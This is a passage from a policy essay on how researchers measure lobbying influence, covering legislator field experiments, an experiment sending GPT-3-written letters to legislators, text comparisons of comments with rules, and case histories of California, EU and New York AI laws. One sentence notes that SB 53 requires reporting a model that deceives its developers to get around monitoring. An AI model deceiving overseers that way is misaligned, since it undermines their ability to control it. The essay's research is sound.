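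The 20-point figure is probably the right report of the result. With 60 legislators in each group and votes fairly evenly split, the standard error is about

√(0.25/60 + 0.25/60) ≈ 0.09

or 9 points, so a 12-point gap would not normally be significant. The same arithmetic is a reason to doubt that the true effect was so large. Unless Bergan's statistical controls made the estimate much more precise, only a gap of about 18 points or more could have reached significance. If the true effect were 5 points, any significant positive result would have overstated it more than threefold.

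Bergan and Richard Cole later ran a similar test with phone calls about an anti-bullying bill in Michigan. They randomly assigned the state's 148 legislators to receive no calls or 22, 33 or 65 calls from constituents. Calls raised the probability of support by about 12 percentage points, and Bergan (2015) reported that the effect did not depend on the legislator's party or gender, or on how competitive the district was. Bergan had suggested that calls might work better than emails in the conclusion to the New Hampshire study, which Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009) reproduces. The Michigan estimate was smaller, even though legislators in the call groups were assigned at least 22 calls each. This is another hint that the New Hampshire figure was too high, though the bills and states also differed.

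More calls did not produce more support, which conflicts with the assumption in *Writing Your Representatives* that every message adds the same amount. The essay uses both experiments to estimate that changing the result of one vote would take 17,000 messages in Michigan and 2.2 million in Congress. Because neither experiment involved Congress, its figure there comes from scaling up by population and then doubling the result. The essay puts the median cost for Congress at $58 million, mostly in volunteers' time, and suggests this would be worth paying for a federal version of New York's RAISE Act.

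### Four experiments with lobbyists

In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) tested whether lobbyists' expertise persuades legislators. They worked with three lobbyists in one Southern and one Northern state, on real bills and budget items. In the table, "support" means cosponsoring a bill in the first experiment and posting a tweet in the others.

| Experiment | Legislators | Lobbyist and issue | Support, control group | Support, lobbied group | Estimated effect in points (standard error) |
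|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, March 2016 | 81 | Citizen advocate, veterans' bills | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| 2, May 2016 | 210 | College's own lobbyist, education budget | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (1.4) |
| 3, January 2017 | 206 | Same lobbyist and issues | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
| 4, March 2018 | 196 | Head of a college association, student aid | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The citizen advocate, a disabled veteran who knew the legislature well, briefed 22 of his 24 assigned legislators in person. The other two lobbyists sent written information, mostly by email. In experiments 2 and 3, the control group also got an email asking for a tweet, but without the research summary, so those experiments measured the effect of adding research to the request.

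None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect. The standard errors in the first three experiments rule out effects larger than about 1 to 3 points, far below the 12-point rise that Christian Grose and others found after lobbyists approached legislators' staff. According to Camp and colleagues, the lobbying in that study worked over dinner but not in the capitol building. These null results don't show that companies waste their money, because Kang's energy study estimated that lobbying can pay for itself by changing a policy's chances by less than a tenth of a point.

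Camp and colleagues also claim that the same information was influential when it came from a nonpartisan legislative staffer, but their own regression doesn't support this. In the first experiment, legislators backed 26.7 percent of the bills on which they were assigned a briefing from the staffer, about 10 percentage points more than in the control group. But by chance, the staffer's briefings covered two popular bills more often than expected. After adjusting for this, the effect was 4 points with a standard error of 3.1, which could easily be chance. An earlier experiment by Zelizer with the same staffer provides better evidence. Briefings in that experiment raised cosponsorship by about 5 points from a base of nearly 10 percent.

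The college's lobbyist left a handful of party leaders out of experiment 2 because he had to contact them regardless of the coin toss, and experiment 4 omitted leaders of the legislature and of key committees. So those experiments provide no evidence about the legislators with the most power over the lobbyists' issues.

### Letters written by AI

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested whether state legislators reply to AI-written letters as often as to human-written ones. In 2020 they asked students to write left- and right-leaning letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. They trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3 on the letters and used it to write hundreds more. Then they sent about 35,000 emails to 7,200 legislators, choosing at random between human and AI letters.

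Writing for Brookings, Kreps and Kriner put the overall difference in reply rates at 2 percent, with no difference on three of the six issues. Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* reports that human letters got more replies on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, while AI letters got more on education. With so many emails, an overall gap of two percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, so some offices probably noticed something. A reply doesn't mean anyone was fooled, either. One office wrote back to a "Rebecca" who had described herself as a single father, and asked whether that was really her name.

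The experiment, published in 2023, is now mainly of historical interest as a test of the technology. It used GPT-3, which came out more than two years before ChatGPT. Letters from a current model would probably give offices fewer clues that a machine wrote them. No one seems to have published a repeat with a newer model, or a test of whether automated letters change votes.

Automated letters may have little effect even in bulk. The Michigan legislators responded no more to 65 calls than to 22. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, based on a survey of state legislators, found that a higher volume of messages had no effect on responsiveness on prominent issues and reduced it on obscure ones. The paper's explanation is that when an extra email costs almost nothing to send, volume carries little information, so legislators rely on whether they trust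 the sender. If so, automated letters may mainly harm real constituents, whose emails would no longer be believed. Professional lobbyists whom the office already knows would lose much less influence.

### Why the results can all be true

People identified as donors got better meetings, constituents' messages changed votes, and lobbyists' research had no effect. These findings are compatible, partly because a better meeting with a legislator doesn't necessarily win a vote. Only nine representatives cosponsored the chemical bill during Kalla and Broockman's study. The share was the same in both groups, and several of the nine had never answered the meeting request. These numbers are too small to show whether better access affected support for the bill.

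The sender probably matters too, since constituents, unlike a college's lobbyist, can vote a legislator out of office. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Alan Yan in which calls from an interest group's staff had no effect on state legislators, while calls from constituents may have had some. The experiments also measured different outcomes. Legislators usually have to vote on a bill that reaches the floor, so a little pressure can sway someone who is undecided, but few legislators tweet about a line in the budget.

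A single contact is also much less than a lobbying campaign. Some legislators in the Northern state were, by chance, assigned to the lobbied group in both 2016 and 2017. They supported the lobbyist's items 1.2 percent of the time, compared with 2.4 percent for those lobbied in neither year. These percentages represent one tweet and two tweets, too few to measure the effect of repeated lobbying.

A New Hampshire state legislator represents about 3,000 people and may get few emails about any one bill. A member of the US House represents about 780,000, and congressional offices typically received 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013, so three emails about an AI bill would be easy to miss.

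Still, some of the differences between these studies may be due to chance. Camp and colleagues point out that party leaders, constituents, reporters and lobbyists can't all have large, independent effects on the same legislator. If three emails regularly moved votes by 20 points, legislators' positions would be far less stable than they are.

### What researchers can't randomise

Grose's *Field Experimental Work on Political Institutions* (2014), a review of this kind of research, accepts that some questions don't suit field experiments. Several of these questions are central to lobbying. A researcher can randomise a meeting request or a dinner, but not a ten-year working relationship. Randomising campaign donations raises legal and practical problems, which is why Kalla and Broockman randomised only whether an office heard about them. A credible threat to spend works because everyone knows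 about it. Every legislator could see what Leading the Future spent against Alex Bores, so none could serve as an unexposed control.

The effect of drafting is also impractical to test in a field experiment, because all legislators vote on the same text, so a clause that a company wrote affects both those it lobbied and those it did not. A researcher would have to randomise which bills the company helped to draft, and would again need thousands of bills to detect a small effect. Hall and Deardorff's theory predicts that lobbyists achieve most by doing work such as drafting for their allies. It also implies that lobbyists who send research to a whole legislature late in the process should change few positions, as Camp and colleagues found.

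The choice of partner also introduces selection bias, because an experiment needs a group that will agree to not lobbying some legislators. Colleges, a veterans' advocate and an anti-bullying campaign could accept that, but a company fighting a liability rule that might cost it $1 billion almost certainly would not. Experiments will therefore mostly cover campaigns in which the lobbyist has less to lose.

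### Experiments on AI and biosecurity policy

None of these experiments concerned AI or biosecurity rules, and there seems to be no published trial of briefings on either subject for legislators or their staff. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) reports field experiments on how staff briefings and discussions among colleagues affect legislators' positions, and the same approach would work with AI bills.

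Suppose a legislature with 150 members is considering ten AI bills, and a staffer briefs each member on five of them, chosen at random. That gives 750 member-bill pairs with a briefing and 750 without. A researcher would need about 680 of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in cosponsorship from 10 to 15 percent. If an AI company briefed a third of the members and a safety group another third, the researcher could also test whether legislators discount information from an interested party, though splitting the sample would make small differences harder to detect. Members would have to keep the briefings to themselves, because sharing them with colleagues would make the two groups more alike and hide part of the effect.

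Biosecurity offers fewer opportunities for field experiments because officials in a few federal agencies and the White House make many of the decisions on DNA screening and pathogen research. Random assignment among a dozen people can't balance the other differences between the groups.

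## Comparing lobbyists' texts with the final rules

When experiments aren't practical, researchers can often use documents instead. They compare a group's requests with each draft and the final text, then look for separate evidence that the requests caused any matches.

### How the comparison works

The researcher collects a group's written requests from public comments, position papers and letters to committees, and splits them into single demands such as "exempt small developers," leaving out general statements such as "we support innovation." Human coders or software match each demand to the clause it concerns. The researcher then follows that clause through successive drafts, notes when it changed, and scores how far the final version meets the demand. The average score is the group's preference attainment.

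With numbers, the score can be the share of the requested change that the group got. Suppose a draft gives AI developers 2 days to report an incident, a company asks for 10, and the final rule allows 4:

(4 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 25%

If officials had always planned to settle on 4 days, the company had no influence, despite its score of 25 percent. If a safety group had nearly persuaded them to allow only 1 day, that score understates the company's influence. The score also depends on what the company requested. If it had asked for 20 days and officials had still settled on 4, its score would have been 11 percent.

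Researchers often use plagiarism software to compare wording. Dwidar and Thomas (2024) used it to measure how much of the language in interest groups' comments was copied into federal agencies' final rules. A long, unusual sentence that appears in both texts is good evidence that one drafter copied the other, or that both copied a third. But shared words are a poor guide to meaning, because changing a single word, such as "shall" to "may", can turn a duty into an option.

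In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) used text similarity to separate editorial changes from substantive ones in rules of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They checked the results by hand and found the method unreliable for that purpose. Their other measurements were more reliable. They broke each rule into obligations, single duties such as a deadline or a reporting requirement, and used a language model to match comments to them. The model's matches agreed closely with those of human readers.

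Breaking rules down this way also shows how much they change between the proposal and the final version. Leahey's *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* provides a baseline, though the true survival rate is probably higher because his method sometimes counts a reworded obligation as a new one. Still, if agencies change a large share of their proposals, many lobbyists' requests will be followed by a change whether or not anyone at the agency read them.

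### Where it goes wrong

Shared boilerplate is the easiest source of error to fix. A comment and a rule may use the same phrase because it comes from a statute or an international standard. Researchers can exclude from the comparison any language that appears in the proposed rule or in older documents. They should also count a joint letter once, however many organisations signed it.

Influence is harder to judge when the government already favoured the request. An agency that had already decided to relax a rule will appear to have been persuaded by every company that asked for the change. Speeches, earlier drafts and internal memoranda from before the request can help show what the agency already intended, but officials do not write down all their intentions.

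Requests that companies make privately may never appear in the public record. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* summarises a study of 90 EPA rules on toxic substances by Wagner, Barnes and Peters. Companies submitted the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated informal meetings with the agency. A company that gets its way before the agency publishes a proposal has no reason to ask for changes afterwards. Comparing the proposal with the final rule would then miss the company's influence, even though it was greatest in this case.

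Some studies come closer to measuring lobbying that happens in private. The White House Office of Management and Budget reviews major rules before agencies issue them, and lobbyists can meet its staff during the review. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) studied more than 1,500 reviewed rules. It used plagiarism software to compare the draft that went into the review with the rule that came out, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*. Rules changed more when groups had lobbied. They were also more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public interest groups had.

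This design narrows down when the change happened. But lobbyists ask for meetings about contentious rules, which the White House would be more likely to change in any case. Haeder and Yackee used a statistical model to correct for this, but the correction depends on the model's assumptions. The software measures how much the text changed, which may differ from how much the change helped the lobbyists.

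### What studies of public comments have found

The best-known evidence of a business advantage is *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee. They analysed more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and concluded that business commenters, but not others, influenced final rules. Business influence also grew with businesses' share of the comments. Earlier studies had found little sign of such an advantage. The result is a correlation, so it can't rule out that businesses commented most heavily where agencies were already inclined to agree with them.

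Agencies respond more readily to small requests. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues that commenters raised about economically important rules. Requests to clarify language succeeded more than half the time, and substantive requests significantly less often. An unweighted success rate would therefore overstate the influence of a group that mostly asked for clarifications.

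Fan and Yao's data give reason to doubt that comments drive rules at all. The EPA revised 69 percent of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5 percent of the rest. Among obligations in the same rulemaking, the difference was smaller and could easily be due to chance, so the overall gap may exist only because contentious rules attract both comments and revisions. Obligations with at least one opponent were no more likely to change than those with at least one supporter. Most revisions were to obligations that no commenter had addressed.

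Some of the obligations that seemed to attract no comment may have been discussed in attached files that Fan and Yao could not analyse, such as a long PDF from a trade association. Organisations often submit their comments as attachments. Over half of EPA comments consist only of an attached file, and Fan and Yao could analyse just 32 percent of the comments in the rulemakings they chose.

In Love's study, about two-thirds of the time agencies cited comments, they did not change the binding text. Tran and colleagues summarise Love's explanation that agencies acknowledge comments, including many they reject from well-resourced groups, to build a record that will stand up in court. The remaining third doesn't measure influence either, since the agency might have made some of those changes anyway.

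Agreement among commenters can mislead too. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) linked companies' charitable grants to comments on federal rules. Shortly after receiving a grant, a non-profit became more likely to comment on the same rules as its donor. Its comments also resembled the donor's more closely than other non-profits' comments did. When a company's grantees commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of that rule was more similar to the company's own comment.

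A company may give to groups that already agree with it, perhaps just as a shared concern comes up. The timing makes this less likely to be the whole explanation but does not rule it out. The last result also concerns the agency's discussion, and Love shows that an agency can discuss a comment at length without changing the rule. Officials should not treat a company and its grantees as independent sources. The same applies to several AI safety groups with one funder.

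### The evidence in comments on AI

To collect comments on AI, Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and found 208 documents. They kept 40 dockets (files for a proposed rule or a request for information) that came from ten agencies and had all led to some government response. These dockets held 13,698 comments. They dropped 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, about 80 percent of them from individuals, and then removed duplicates and supplementary attachments, which left 2,664. The statistical results list 26 dockets, perhaps because the other 14 had no comments that survived the filters.

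Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model then extracted the citations and the sentences containing them. To test it, the researchers marked up 4,813 passages by hand in 101 documents. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's extractions that were right with the share of the true items it found, and have a maximum of 1. The model scored 0.86 on citing sentences, 0.81 on links, 0.81 on footnotes and references, and 0.70 on authors' affiliations. Near matches counted as correct, though the paper gives the required similarity for sentences as 85 percent in one place and 75 percent in another.

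A business comment of typical length contained about four citations. Civil society and university comments of the same length contained between nine and ten, or 2.3 and 2.4 times as many, respectively. Trade associations and coalitions cited 1.7 times as many sources as businesses and more than three times as many legal sources. Some companies may therefore leave the formal evidence to their associations. If so, the figures for individual businesses understate how much evidence industry supplies.

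More than half of the 779 commenters in the self-citation analysis cited their own organisation's work at least once. Thirty-eight commenters, from inside and outside industry, made 55 percent of all the self-citations. They were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of the citations were to preprints (papers that had not yet passed peer review), compared with 39 percent for universities.

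These results are good evidence about who supplies references, but weaker evidence against information capture, which is partly about volume, because comparing comments of equal length removes much of the difference in volume. In the researchers' model, doubling a comment's length multiplies its references by about 2.4 (assuming the model uses natural logarithms), so a business that wrote twice as much as a university would supply about as many references.

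These data do not measure influence on rules. They include no outcomes, because many of the dockets never led to a regulation, and the researchers did not examine what each citation was used to argue. Citations may well matter, since former EPA regulators said in a survey cited by Tran and colleagues that they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. But an agency could value a university's 20 references and still adopt a clause that a company proposed without citing anything.

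### California's training-data law, draft by draft

AB 2013 requires developers to publish information about the data they used to train AI systems. Its drafting is unusually well documented. Open States, a site that tracks state legislation, lists seven versions from January to September 2024, and the committee analyses from that period quote lobbyists' letters.

In April, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 2013 unless legislators amended it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024) answers the coalition's four numbered requests in turn. The table compares the requests with the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) as Governor Newsom signed it that September. The scores are rough judgements on a scale from 0 to 1.

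| Industry request | Committee's answer in April | Enacted law | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarify "training" and cover only high-risk systems | Suggested a clearer definition of training | Covers generative AI at any level of risk | 0.5 |
| Narrow the definition of "developer" | Called it broad but not vague | Still includes anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use | 0 |
| Exempt systems already in use | Rejected a broad exemption but suggested a narrow one | Exempts systems released before 2022 | 0.5 |
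| Rule out private lawsuits | Saw no clear need | No such clause | 0 |

The average is 25 percent. It would be 38 percent if a coder gave half a point for minor changes to the definition of "developer", or 40 percent if the coder instead counted the coalition's complaint about trade secrets as a fifth request that was met. A single score therefore means little, but such scores are useful for comparing many groups under the same coding rules.

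The coalition's complaint about trade secrets produced the clearest change. The coalition had argued in its letter that developers set themselves apart partly through their choice of data, and that the bill did not protect their trade secrets. The April draft required a description of each dataset, and the committee proposed replacing this with a "high-level summary of the datasets". The committee explained in its analysis that detailed descriptions, taken together, might let competitors work out exactly what data a developer had used.

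In this case, there is some evidence that the letter influenced the amendment as well as matching it. The letter came first, and the committee then gave much the same reason for the change, though it rejected several of the coalition's other requests. But committee staff could have thought of the problem themselves. Oakland Privacy, which supported the bill, had warned that highly technical disclosures would be almost useless to the public, and the summary could also have been a response to that concern.

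The definition of AI shows how a text match can mislead. In June, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024) quoted an industry letter that asked for a definition that, like the OECD's, recognised "varying levels of autonomy". The version under review already defined AI as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy". The Assembly committee had proposed that wording in April, to match other AI bills it had passed. The letter seems to have been responding to an old draft, but software that searched the final law for the letter's request would still count it as a lobbying success.

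The June version also let developers give the number of data points in general ranges, and it exempted systems built for national security and AI that operates aircraft. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, attribute these changes to pressure from opponents. That is plausible for the ranges, but there is little public evidence of it for the aircraft exemption, since neither committee's list of opponents includes an aviation company or association. Whoever wanted that exemption may have asked for it privately or through a broader business group.

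In August, legislators narrowed the bill to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. This only partly matched the coalition's request for a limit based on risk. The change probably helped some coalition members more than it helped AI developers. The coalition included banks, insurers and land title companies, and its letter had complained that the bill covered even simple statistical models. The August version dropped most such models but still applied to OpenAI and Google. The California Labor Federation had backed the bill because of systems that help decide whom to hire and how to evaluate workers. Many of these were not generative, so the narrower bill no longer covered them.

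The Assembly committee listed eight groups that opposed the bill unless amended, but the software association SIIA described its own position as part of a joint effort. Counting the groups' requests as eight separate sets would therefore exaggerate the breadth of the opposition. Suggestions also came from outside industry. The Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, reports in *California approves Training Data Transparency Act, now on Gov. Newsom’s desk* that it offered changes to strengthen and clarify the bill.

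The votes are consistent with a compromise. The Assembly passed the bill by 56 to 8 in May, according to the public broadcaster KQED, and approved the narrower version by 75 to 0 in August. But the bill's author, Jacqui Irwin, may not have needed much persuading, since the technology lobby group TechNet had named her its legislator of the year in 2017.

The narrower wording affected what companies disclosed after the law took effect in 2026. Shen and colleagues found that OpenAI and Google posted short, vague statements. Anthropic's was the most detailed, but they judged none of the statements specific enough to protect personal data or copyright. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, arguing that even this version would force it to reveal trade secrets. A coder who scored the lobbyists' request as fully met would need to account for xAI's objection.

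### OpenAI's 2022 paper and the EU AI Act

In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent a seven-page paper on the draft AI Act to officials at the European Commission and the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate. TIME obtained the paper and reported in June 2023 that several of the company's proposals had made it into what it called the law's final text, which was the European Parliament's negotiating position. The Act took its final form in 2024, and that version is the better one to compare with OpenAI's paper.

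| OpenAI's position in 2022 | The 2024 Act |
|---|---|
| Systems should not count as high-risk just because their output could pass for human work; labelling is enough | No such high-risk category, but a duty to mark AI-generated content |
| Systems that merely assist people, for example by drafting job descriptions or exam questions, should not be high-risk | Exempts many systems that do only preparatory or narrow procedural tasks |
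| GPT-3 is not high-risk in itself | General-purpose models have a separate category with duties of their own |

The agreement is substantial, but there are other explanations for each match. The Parliament's lead negotiators had proposed the high-risk category for human-seeming output as an amendment in April 2022. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no such category and already required people to disclose deepfakes, so removing the amendment restored what the Commission had proposed before OpenAI wrote to it. The Parliament dropped the amendment from its own text. OpenAI did not address its paper to the Parliament, though it may have lobbied members separately.

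The paper more plausibly influenced the exemption for systems that merely assist. In December 2022, three months after the paper, the Council agreed to exempt systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. The timing fits, and the Council had received the paper. But the governments' negotiators already seem to have been working on a similar exemption by mid-September, and every company that sold software for hiring or lending had reason to want one.

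TIME reported that Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar treatment of general-purpose models. The release of ChatGPT then changed the debate. The final Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. These duties, which a code of practice later spelled out, were not in the drafts OpenAI was responding to in 2022. Scoring only OpenAI's original request would capture the obligations the company avoided but miss the new ones it received.

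The same records show that OpenAI staff met Commission officials in June 2022. The documents therefore establish that OpenAI had access to officials and that there is a good deal of agreement between its paper and the final rules. To show that the paper influenced the rules, a researcher would need evidence such as a Council memorandum that cites the paper, or distinctive wording that appears first in the paper and then in a draft.

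### Comments on the US AI Action Plan

The White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan in February 2025, received more than 10,000 comments and published the plan that July. Tran and colleagues cite work by Karakanta and others that maps the views in public submissions to the US government on AI. It uses topic modelling, which sorts texts by the words that tend to occur together. No published study seems to have traced requests from the Action Plan comments into the plan and tested whether they changed it.

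The White House published no draft of its AI plan for comment, so researchers can compare the requests submitted in the consultation with the final plan, but they can't see what the plan would have contained without those requests. President Trump's order of January 2025 provides a partial baseline. It told officials to review his predecessor's AI policies and remove obstacles to American AI leadership. Because the order came before the consultation, agreement between the plan and a company's request for lighter regulation is weak evidence that the company persuaded anyone.

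More specific requests are more informative, and OpenAI's had mixed results. It asked the government to override state AI laws, but the plan only directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding. OpenAI also asked the government to protect developers' freedom to train on copyrighted work, which the plan did not address.

Artists and other creative workers had campaigned against that second request. Tran and colleagues reproduce two nearly identical letters, probably from this consultation, in which an animation artist and a small-business owner object to special copyright exceptions for OpenAI and Google. The plan's silence on copyright was a setback for OpenAI and at least a temporary success for the artists. But it doesn't show that either side's comments had any effect, since the White House could have left copyright out without reading them.

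## Interviews and case histories of AI laws

Comparing documents misses what companies asked for in private, but researchers can interview people who work on AI policy and know something about those requests. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, reports 17 interviews about general-purpose AI from January and February 2024. The experts included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. None of them worked for a company that develops general-purpose models.

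### What the experts described

| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (steering which problems and solutions officials consider) | 15 |
| Direct contact with officials | 13 |
| Influence on academics | 10 |
| Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |
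| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Swamping officials with information | 1 |

Interviewees described practices that do not appear in lobbying reports, which would show, at most, that a company had contacted the House. A think-tank executive had attended dinners that stretched the limits on gifts. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they have more data than anyone in Congress. Other interviewees thought companies published voluntary safety policies partly to set the pattern for later regulation.

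These counts don't measure how much each channel changes policy. The interviewer showed people a table of channels and asked which mattered most, which may have reminded them of some they would not have raised. Agenda-setting is also a broad category that covers warnings about China, voluntary commitments and the choice of safety metrics. And a common tactic can be weak. If every company hosts dinners and one company kills a bill by threatening to leave the state, most experts will mention the dinners, even though the threat had more effect.

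Only four experts named donations as an important channel, but these counts predate the tens of millions of dollars that AI super PACs spent on the 2026 elections.

Most of the experts did not think companies had captured US AI policy. They worried mainly about weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One economist said barriers to entry hardly matter when training a model costs billions anyway. Birhane, Angius and colleagues are much more pessimistic in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They count 249 instances of capture mechanisms, most often attempts to influence how people talk and think about AI. This broadly agrees with the experts' emphasis on agenda-setting, but it is again a count of attempts.

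### Two tests for a causal claim

Process tracing tests a causal claim about one case by checking for the evidence each step predicts. Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011) explains the main tests with a Sherlock Holmes story. A hoop test looks for evidence that must be present if the claim is true. One suspect carried a possible murder weapon, which kept him under suspicion but didn't prove his guilt. A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be hard to explain if the claim were false. Somebody drugged a stable boy's curried mutton, and the maid had brought the dish from the horse trainer's house, so the plot must have begun there.

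An example with invented numbers shows why the two tests work differently. Suppose a researcher starts out 50 percent confident that a company's lobbying changed a clause.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Confidence if found | Confidence if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop: the company asked for the change beforehand | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
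| Smoking gun: a memo says officials changed it for the company | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

Failing a hoop test nearly rules out the claim that lobbying influenced a law, but passing adds little support because companies ask for many things that officials were going to do anyway. A memo showing that lobbying influenced officials would be close to proof, but not finding one means little, since officials rarely write such memos and seldom release them. Collier warns that the same evidence can count as strong or weak depending on what the researcher already knows about the case.

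### SB 1047 and SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have made developers of the largest models certify their safety measures under penalty of perjury, created a state agency to oversee them, and let the attorney general sue before a model had harmed anyone.

In July, Anthropic wrote to Wiener offering to support the bill if he amended it. The company wanted him to drop the new agency and limit enforcement before harm occurred. In August, an Assembly committee removed the agency and the perjury penalty, and limited most lawsuits to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat. It also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care".

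Anthropic's letter passes the hoop tests because it preceded the changes and asked for several of them. Wiener's public statement that he had accepted a number of Anthropic's proposals is close to a smoking gun. He had some reason to exaggerate, since naming a respected AI company made the bill look moderate, but his statement is still much better evidence than a match between two texts.

The evidence that companies caused the veto is weaker, and no public record shows that a particular company changed Newsom's mind. OpenAI, Meta, Google and several investors opposed the bill, and Newsom heard from its opponents. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), his stated objection was that the bill applied strict standards based on model size without adequately considering whether a system was used in high-risk settings. Investors had made a similar argument for regulating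 uses rather than models. But Newsom signed AB 2013, the training-data law, in the same month despite industry opposition, so a company's objection was not enough for a veto.

The safety groups that sponsored SB 1047 got it through both houses, but Newsom vetoed it. He then appointed a group of experts, who recommended a focus on transparency. Wiener had introduced the safety groups' next bill, SB 53, as a smaller bill on whistleblowers and public computing. After the experts' recommendation, he turned it into a transparency bill, which Newsom signed in September 2025. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who report serious risks.

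Legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it by removing a requirement for independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and narrowing the incidents that developers had to report. San Francisco Public Press describes the second change as turning an early-warning system into a record of disasters, because companies would report an incident only after it led to deaths, injuries or huge losses. That slightly overstates the change, since the law also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt.

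City & State New York (2025) attributes the changes in SB 53 to AI developers. That is plausible, since companies had fought audit requirements elsewhere. However, Wiener knew from the veto roughly what Newsom would refuse to sign, and he could have made the same cuts to avoid another veto. If lobbying caused the first veto, it may also have weakened SB 53 a year later, even without further lobbying.

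### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Industry groups including NetChoice lobbied against it and lost, then asked Governor Kathy Hochul to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* cites state records showing that the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in 2025.

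In December, Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with text nearly identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She and the legislators settled on a slightly stronger version. She signed the original act that month on the understanding that they would amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

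| | Passed in June 2025 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban |
| Independent audits | Required | Not required |
| Size of harm covered | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
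| Dedicated oversight office | None | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the ban and audits dropped from the bill, and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* sets out the final terms. The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents was a gain for the bill's supporters, because California allows 15 days. But New York also copied California's narrower definition of an incident, so companies have to report fewer incidents.

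Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure* reports that Assemblyman Alex Bores, who co-wrote the act, blamed pressure from large technology companies for Hochul's rewrite. His claim meets two conditions that are necessary but not sufficient for it to be true: industry groups lobbied the governor before she acted, and Bloomberg Government's *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) reports that her text removed key provisions they opposed. Bores had a stake in the dispute, though, and was running for Congress against industry-funded opposition.

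Hochul said she wanted a common standard with California while the federal government failed to act, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Some details fit her explanation better than they fit industry lobbying. The text copied from California's law lowered the number of deaths or injuries that counted as a catastrophe, which developers had no obvious reason to want. Unnamed sources in Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* also said that her draft went further than Tech:NYC, the local industry group, had sought, and that she ignored the group's preference for some of the original wording.

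Those details make it unlikely that Tech:NYC dictated the draft, but national companies may still have influenced it, since they would save money if both states had the same rules. Hochul's explanation also doesn't show that she would have rewritten the bill without lobbying, since she could have asked for a common standard before the legislature passed it.

Campaign money is another possible explanation. Sources told The American Prospect that Hochul had delayed her decision to get as much as possible from both sides, and supporters of the bill had held a fundraiser for her too. This is hearsay, but it is a reason to be wary of treating only the companies' money as pressure. Industry lobbying probably contributed to the rewrite, but it is much less certain that lobbying determined its content.

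### The drive for federal preemption

| Date | Attempt to override state AI laws | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium in the budget bill | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Late 2025 | Preemption clause for the annual defence bill | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | Executive order by President Trump | Agencies carried it out only in part |
| March 2026 | White House framework for a federal law | No law so far |
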